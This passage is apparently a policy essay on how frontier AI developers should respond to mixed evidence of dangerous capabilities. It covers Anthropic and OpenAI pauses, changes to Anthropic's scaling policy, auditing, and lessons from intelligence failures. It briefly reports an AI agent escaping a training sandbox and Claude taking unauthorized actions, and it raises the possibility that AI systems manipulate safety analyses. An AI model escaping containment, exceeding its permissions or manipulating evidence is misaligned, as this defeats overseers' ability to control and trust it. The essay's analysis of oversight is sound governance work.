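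The US government has set up a similar step. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes an executive order that tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A single benchmark score triggers the review, which is reasonable for a voluntary measure this mild.

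OpenAI's monitoring of its own research shows how a graded response can work within an hour. When the system detects that a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own description, people take that final step. Fortune also reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

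InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to. The control system has a stricter default, according to the same report, because the output also stops if that system fails. The reactor rule that counts a dead channel as a vote to shut down follows the same principle.

### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several partial measures on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down. News reports tended to conflate the measures, though they restrict different things.

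The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.) According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reason was that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to improve both, especially the protection of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

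Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

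The last measure was a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company calls this an experiment. Safety research is exempt, according to InfoQ. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

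OpenAI described a pause of its own the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a training sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. It doesn't specify the first limit or who would enforce it.

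| Measure | Evidence the company gave | Written trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, 7 August | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes, the Critical threshold |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing, September | An agent escaped from a sandbox | None named |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Security and alignment below a newly raised standard | None named |
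| Anthropic pauses general releases | Misuse classifiers below the necessary standard | None named |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | None needed | Yes, for future models that advance the frontier |

Only the August measures came from a capability threshold that OpenAI had published in advance. The training delay began in the same month that Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met, so a connection is plausible. But the passage announcing the delay cites neither that threshold nor a test result, so outsiders can't predict what would make Anthropic delay training again.

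The waiting period is the most useful template for a commitment. It starts when training ends, whatever the tests show, so conflicting results can't delay it. Someone still has to judge whether a model advances the frontier, but that is easier than judging whether it is dangerous.

The effect of these measures is uncertain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days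 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These are medians of very wide ranges. They also leave out the main purpose of the training delay, which was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. If Anthropic makes little progress on security or alignment, the delay will have had almost no benefit.

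A delay may cost developers less than they fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected a six-week delay to seriously damage the company.

### Could partial measures become an excuse?

The main objection to graded responses is that developers will take the easy measure and never get to the hard one. General Short's choice in Hawaii of the sabotage alert, the least disruptive one he had, illustrates this risk.

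Recent AI policy gives this worry some support. Semafor describes Anthropic's original commitment as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

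Flexible responses also let a developer decide that its case is different. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its work after incidents with its models, and had resumed most of it under new safeguards. The pause may have been the right length, but outsiders had no way to tell without a written condition for ending it.

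A reader of Amodei's announcement raised a similar doubt about the November delay, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a sham pause would be risky after such a public statement, because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work. Nolan puts the number at dozens of technical staff so far, with more than 100 to follow. These moves are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

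The concern is partly justified. When the probability is between 4.8 and 8.3 percent, a developer with no partial measure should take the full one, but a developer with a partial measure that averts half of the loss should take only that. Above 8.3 percent, the partial measure is an excuse for not taking the full one. A developer can also extend the range as far as it likes by exaggerating what its partial measure achieves. If the measure averted 18 of the 20 units of loss, for instance, the full one would not be worth adding until the probability reached 31 percent.

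The better remedy for this problem is to limit how long a developer can stay at the first level. Removing the partial measure wouldn't solve it, because a developer whose only option is a long halt has an even stronger motive to find the evidence unconvincing and do nothing. In 2025, all three leading companies acted while still uncertain when the necessary safeguards were manageable.

### Slow protections and permanent harm

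Some protections take so long to build that a trigger based on test results comes too late. Suppose it takes 18 months to protect model weights against a capable state, and models reach the dangerous level six months after the first worrying result. A developer that starts work at the first warning will have dangerous models without that protection for a year, unless it halts development.

In August, OpenAI could pause many Astra jobs until engineers moved them to secure environments. A pause to build weight security might have to last a year or more, which no company has shown any willingness to accept. The slowest protections therefore shouldn't depend on test results at all. A developer should start them on a fixed date, or when it forecasts that the danger will arrive within the time they take to build.

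Other harms are permanent. A developer can withdraw a model from its website, but it can't recall weights that have been published or stolen. Monitoring may only reveal a theft after the weights are gone, so it averts little of the loss in the calculation. Delaying the irreversible step averts much more. With mixed evidence, a developer could therefore keep offering a model through its own monitored service while refusing to publish the weights, even though refusing may cost more than extra monitoring.

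Partial measures also burden users, who object more when the measures are hidden from them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after it initially obscured when it was applying certain safeguards to Claude Fable 5. Developers should rarely need to hide that a filter exists, even if they have to hide how it works.

### A sample clause

The following clause covers a model that may be able to break into well-defended computer systems. Its thresholds come from the calculation, and a real developer would have to replace them with its own.

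1. *First level.* If any listed test is positive, or the company puts the probability of the dangerous capability above 1 percent, then within 24 hours it will run the model only in isolated environments, monitor all use of the model with tools, and limit outside access to vetted defenders. It will also start preparing the second level.
2. *Further tests.* Within seven days the company will choose at least one new test that doesn't share its questions or setup with the earlier ones, and will publish which results would raise or lower its estimate. It will finish the test by day 30. An unfinished test counts as positive.
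3. *Second level.* If the probability, based on all the results, is above 8 percent at any time, the company will stop training the model and withhold it from release until the safeguards meet the published standard.
4. *Unresolved conflict.* If the probability is still between 1 and 8 percent on day 30, the company has 30 more days for one more new test. If it is still in that range on day 60, the second level takes effect automatically.
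5. *Lifting the measures.* The company may lift the first level only when the probability is below 1 percent, and must publish every result and its estimate when it does so.

Unlike Short's orders, the clause specifies the danger and matches the measures to it. The deadline is realistic for hacking, since OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability in Astra to finding it. OpenAI set no deadline for that finding when it announced its first measures on 7 August.

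The fourth point goes against the calculation, which still favors the partial measure on day 60 at a probability of 4.2 percent. Escalating adds an expected loss of about 0.44, nearly half the loss from a false alarm. This is worth accepting because a company could otherwise stay at the first level indefinitely by choosing inconclusive tests. The company can avoid the extra loss by choosing a good test, because one result as informative as those in the example would move the probability above or below the disputed range.

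For biological weapons, 30 days is too short to run a laboratory trial, but a deadline of a year or more would leave the first level in force until the model was out of date. A developer could recruit participants and prepare the laboratory before it finishes training the model, then run a smaller trial within about three months. The smaller trial would be more likely to miss a real effect, so a negative result would lower the probability less. The developer would therefore reach the deadline with the conflict unresolved more often.

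## Who should decide when the evidence is mixed, and with how much discretion?

A clause like the one above sets cutoffs and deadlines, but somebody still has to judge whether the probability of danger is 7 percent or 9. The people who know most about the model usually work for the company that would have to stop training it. A commitment can limit their discretion with fixed rules, or it can let them use their judgement and require them to explain it.

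Fixed rules make unwelcome evidence harder to dismiss when a launch is near, and outsiders can check whether a company followed them.

One argument for allowing judgement is that tests go out of date quickly. A developer that promised in 2024 to act when a model beat experts on written virology questions would have had to act in 2025, whether or not the model could help a novice in a laboratory. A company is also likely to rewrite a rule that requires something its leaders consider senseless, probably just when the rule is about to apply, which is when the company's judgement deserves the least trust.

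### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In 2024, Anthropic stopped choosing its tests in advance. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also removed most of the fixed consequences. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, set out the differences in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
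| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No general promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | Measures for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from states | A company commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated research | Two thresholds, the lower one at replacing an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, at two years of progress in one |
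| Public account of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

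Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old rules had begun to distort the company's assessment of risk. Leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Concluding that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have triggered a pause or slowdown that he thought unwise for one company to undertake alone. This would have put the company under constant pressure to argue that its models were still below the threshold.

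Karnofsky prefers ambitious but achievable targets, such as the filters against weapons advice, which needed work from many departments with other priorities. A pause is harder to specify because whether it would help depends on politics and on what evidence would persuade others. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone can reliably describe those circumstances in advance.

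Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending its decision, but part of his account is unflattering to the company because it implies that a severe enough consequence would have made candid reporting difficult. The new policy reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, since a company can also slant a risk report to avoid embarrassment.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because invoking the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models used only internally.

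Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and governments, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would not have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the looser commitments without the reports. Williams and Freund suggest additional promises that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

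### Should a threshold count when the crossing looks harmless?

Many critics objected less to the new text of Anthropic's policy than to the company replacing the old text. Some recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as a binding promise, and argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever they become inconvenient. A proposed remedy that goes much further would have developers ask what commitments people would have written in 2020, recognize that models have since met many of the conditions, and pause until safety researchers agree on what to do.

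Mowshowitz takes a more moderate position. He expects a leading company to alter or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will always find reasons why it shouldn't. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since nobody would dare write a strict rule that could never be relaxed, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

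In November 2026, less than nine months after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old policy's upper research threshold also used the measure of two years of progress in one, and staff understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers. A critic can therefore say that Anthropic removed the requirement shortly before it would have applied. Karnofsky's argument suggests that if Anthropic had kept the old rule, it would never have made the declaration. The old threshold also concerned what a model could do, so a declaration based on a forecast might not have counted.

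Though nobody can test which outcome was more likely, Karnofsky's argument supports changing a consequence that a company can't carry out, but it gives no reason to let the company make the change alone. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people decide whether the evidence of risk is adequate, and the officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The board's approval is a real check, but nobody outside the company's governance has to agree.

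### Changes that companies did not announce

Outsiders can hold a company to a revised commitment only if they know what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much outsiders could learn from the companies' own explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and the accompanying changelogs, marked-up texts and announcements. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

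A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, the people responsible for it, or what the company would disclose. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| What a reader would learn from the company's account | Material changes | Share |
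|---|---|---|
| The commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Something about it or its general type changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

These 392 changes come from the eight pairs for which the company published an account. xAI, the developer in the other four, published none. Across all twelve pairs, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them somewhere less binding. Readers could not fully identify the change from the company's account in 70 percent of these cases, compared with 52 percent of cases where the change strengthened a commitment.

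Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 material changes. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments but gave no sign of 27 of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. On a smaller scale, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had removed the only number in its threshold for AI research, a doubling of the historical pace.

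Zhu's figures are less certain than they look because no second person has confirmed them. Language models did much of the first coding and all the independent checks, and all the models were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study. In one check, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed on 94 percent of the sample about whether the company's account mentioned the change at all, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers it to 20 percent. The share of weakened commitments leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

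Even with these doubts, the remedy takes little enough effort to be worth adopting. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and the EU code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though not of version 3.0. These copies show every edit, but readers still have to work out which edits matter.

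### Who has to prove what?

Discretion matters most when nobody can settle whether a model is dangerous, so a commitment needs a default for those cases. The safety measures can apply until the developer rules out the danger, which keeps protections in place during doubt, or only once someone has shown the danger, which lets the developer carry on as usual. The default also affects how well a developer tests its models.

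Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the prior probability of danger is 10 percent and the cutoff is 4.8 percent. Under a rule-out standard the measures are already in force, so a further test can only help the developer. A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would be negative 83 percent of the time. A negative result would lower the probability of danger to 2.4 percent, so the developer could lift the measures. A test with the same specificity but only 30 percent sensitivity would be negative slightly more often, 88 percent of the time, but the probability would fall only to 8 percent and the measures would stay. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for the more sensitive test.

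If the reviewer merely counts negative results, the developer has no reason to run stronger tests, because a weaker test gives it a better chance of lifting the measures and probably costs less. A rule-out standard therefore works only if the developer must also show that its tests would have caught the danger.

If the measures apply only after someone shows that the model is dangerous, further testing can only hurt the developer. The developer can avoid the measures by testing little, testing late or making only a half-hearted effort to draw out the model's abilities. Outside testing helps because the evidence no longer depends on the developer, which would prefer not to find it.

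A rule-out standard can also discourage testing if no affordable test could satisfy it, because the developer then has more to gain from redefining the threshold. Anthropic could keep its biological safeguards in place while the evidence remained ambiguous, but a pause of several years on the same evidence would have put heavy pressure on whoever wrote the next assessment to justify ending it. A developer's commitment to a strict rule-out standard is therefore most credible for measures it could keep in place indefinitely.

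Version 3.0 puts the burden of proof on developers, but only as a recommendation to the industry. They would need to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. While the risk of sabotage is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rely mostly on what models can't do. For automated research, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, because by then AI systems might have produced much of the analysis and could have manipulated it.

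### Leaders, committees, evaluators or governments?

Whoever applies these standards needs enough knowledge to judge the evidence, enough independence to report an unwelcome conclusion, and the power to act on it. None of the candidates has all of these.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Has full access and can act within hours | Answers for lost sales and a lost lead |
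| Internal committee | Knows the tests and their flaws | Leaders appoint its members and can overrule them |
| Outside evaluator | Can disagree in public | Depends on the company for access, and sometimes for payment |
| Evaluator stationed at the company | Sees results early and can ask for more | May come to share the staff's assumptions |
| Government body | Can have legal power to stop a release | Often lacks technical staff, and may follow political priorities |

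At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's leaders make the final decision. As a check on them, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

When version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report, the reviewer gets the report after executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board, and has 30 days to comment. The review can therefore embarrass the company but may come too late to change the decision. Anthropic hopes to have future reviews finished before the board sees the report. It also concedes that the policy's recommendations would probably work best if third parties, rather than the companies themselves, decided which developers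 must argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are good enough.

Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's did at Anthropic in the autumn, can learn much more than those who receive a finished report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar but permanent arrangement, with inspectors stationed at every operating nuclear power plant. They work for the regulator, so the plant's owner can't dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. AI evaluators who rely on a company's invitation don't have that protection.

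### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 gives outside auditors a limited role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers at each company: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

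On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later. The wording on board committees is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

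The auditors may therefore start before the companies have any minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing. They will also be checking controls, which is different from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with excellent monitoring could pass its audit and still interpret every mixed result in its own favour. The accord would address this problem better if the auditors also had to publish whether they agreed with the company's conclusion about each threshold.

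### Could a government council decide?

The US government already tests some models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements with the government in May. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that in October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing.

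In August 2026, a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed a federal AI risks council that would meet every week (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer). Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. For each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario. It would send this to one senior White House official with the authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response or alert the president.

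The council would fix two of the problems seen in 1941 and 1973 by bringing scattered evidence together and having one named person who must respond to it. Weekly meetings also suit a fast-moving field. But the proposal calls for no new law, and none of the listed powers would let the official stop a release or declare that a company's trigger had fired. Company representatives would also help assess their own companies' models, in a document that the public couldn't read.

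The council would need people who can tell a serious result from a flawed test. The commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the government must rebuild this expertise. Without it, officials would depend on the companies' interpretation of the evidence, so their involvement would give the decision more authority but not make it much more independent.

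### Why reform does not abolish surprise

Intelligence services have tried many of these ideas. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reorganisation could prevent all intelligence failures. He found that in the best-known cases, the most serious mistakes usually came from the leaders who received the intelligence rather than those who collected or analysed it. Better procedures can't remove ambiguity from the evidence or make a busy leader open-minded, and a reform that fixes one fault tends to cause or worsen another.

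Asking analysts to assume the worst makes them less likely to miss an attack, but it also produces more false alarms, and leaders learn to discount the warnings. The weekly council would face the same problem if it presented a most dangerous plausible story at every meeting. Letting several agencies argue their case exposes leaders to more views, but it also lets them pick the one they already held. Betts also doubted the value of official devil's advocates, because colleagues can listen politely to someone whose job is to object and then ignore the objection.

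A devil's advocate who always objects is as likely to object when the danger is real as when it isn't. The objection itself therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the reasons behind it can justify changing an estimate of the danger. So an AI company that appoints someone to argue that every model has crossed its threshold should require its leaders to answer those arguments in writing.

Israel adopted both of these reforms after 1973. It built up research outside military intelligence, so that the government would no longer depend on a single assessment, and it set up a small devil's-advocate unit within military intelligence. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its staff criticised the division's work and wrote papers arguing against the accepted view, even when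 there was no new information. The papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so middle managers couldn't hold them back.

The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault but considered it unrealistic. The night before the attack, officers discussed several unusual signs, including Israeli SIM cards that Hamas members had activated in Gaza, and found innocent explanations for them. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published its own inquiry a week later and admitted that it too had failed to treat the plan as a real threat. Because the two agencies shared the same assumption,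 they provided much less protection than two independent judgements would have.

*The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that an analyst had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the group's attack plan. A colonel praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst had raised the possibility without a devil's advocate. The missing safeguard was a rule requiring some precaution after such a warning, even if the colonel remained unconvinced.

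The reforms may still have helped, since nobody knows how many bad estimates they corrected in the fifty years between the two attacks. Betts thought reform could improve results at the margin, but he concluded that leaders should also plan for the failures that remain. The Israeli army's inquiry similarly concluded that the border needs enough forces to withstand an attack without warning. For AI developers, the equivalent is a minimum level of security and monitoring that stays in place whatever the evaluators conclude.
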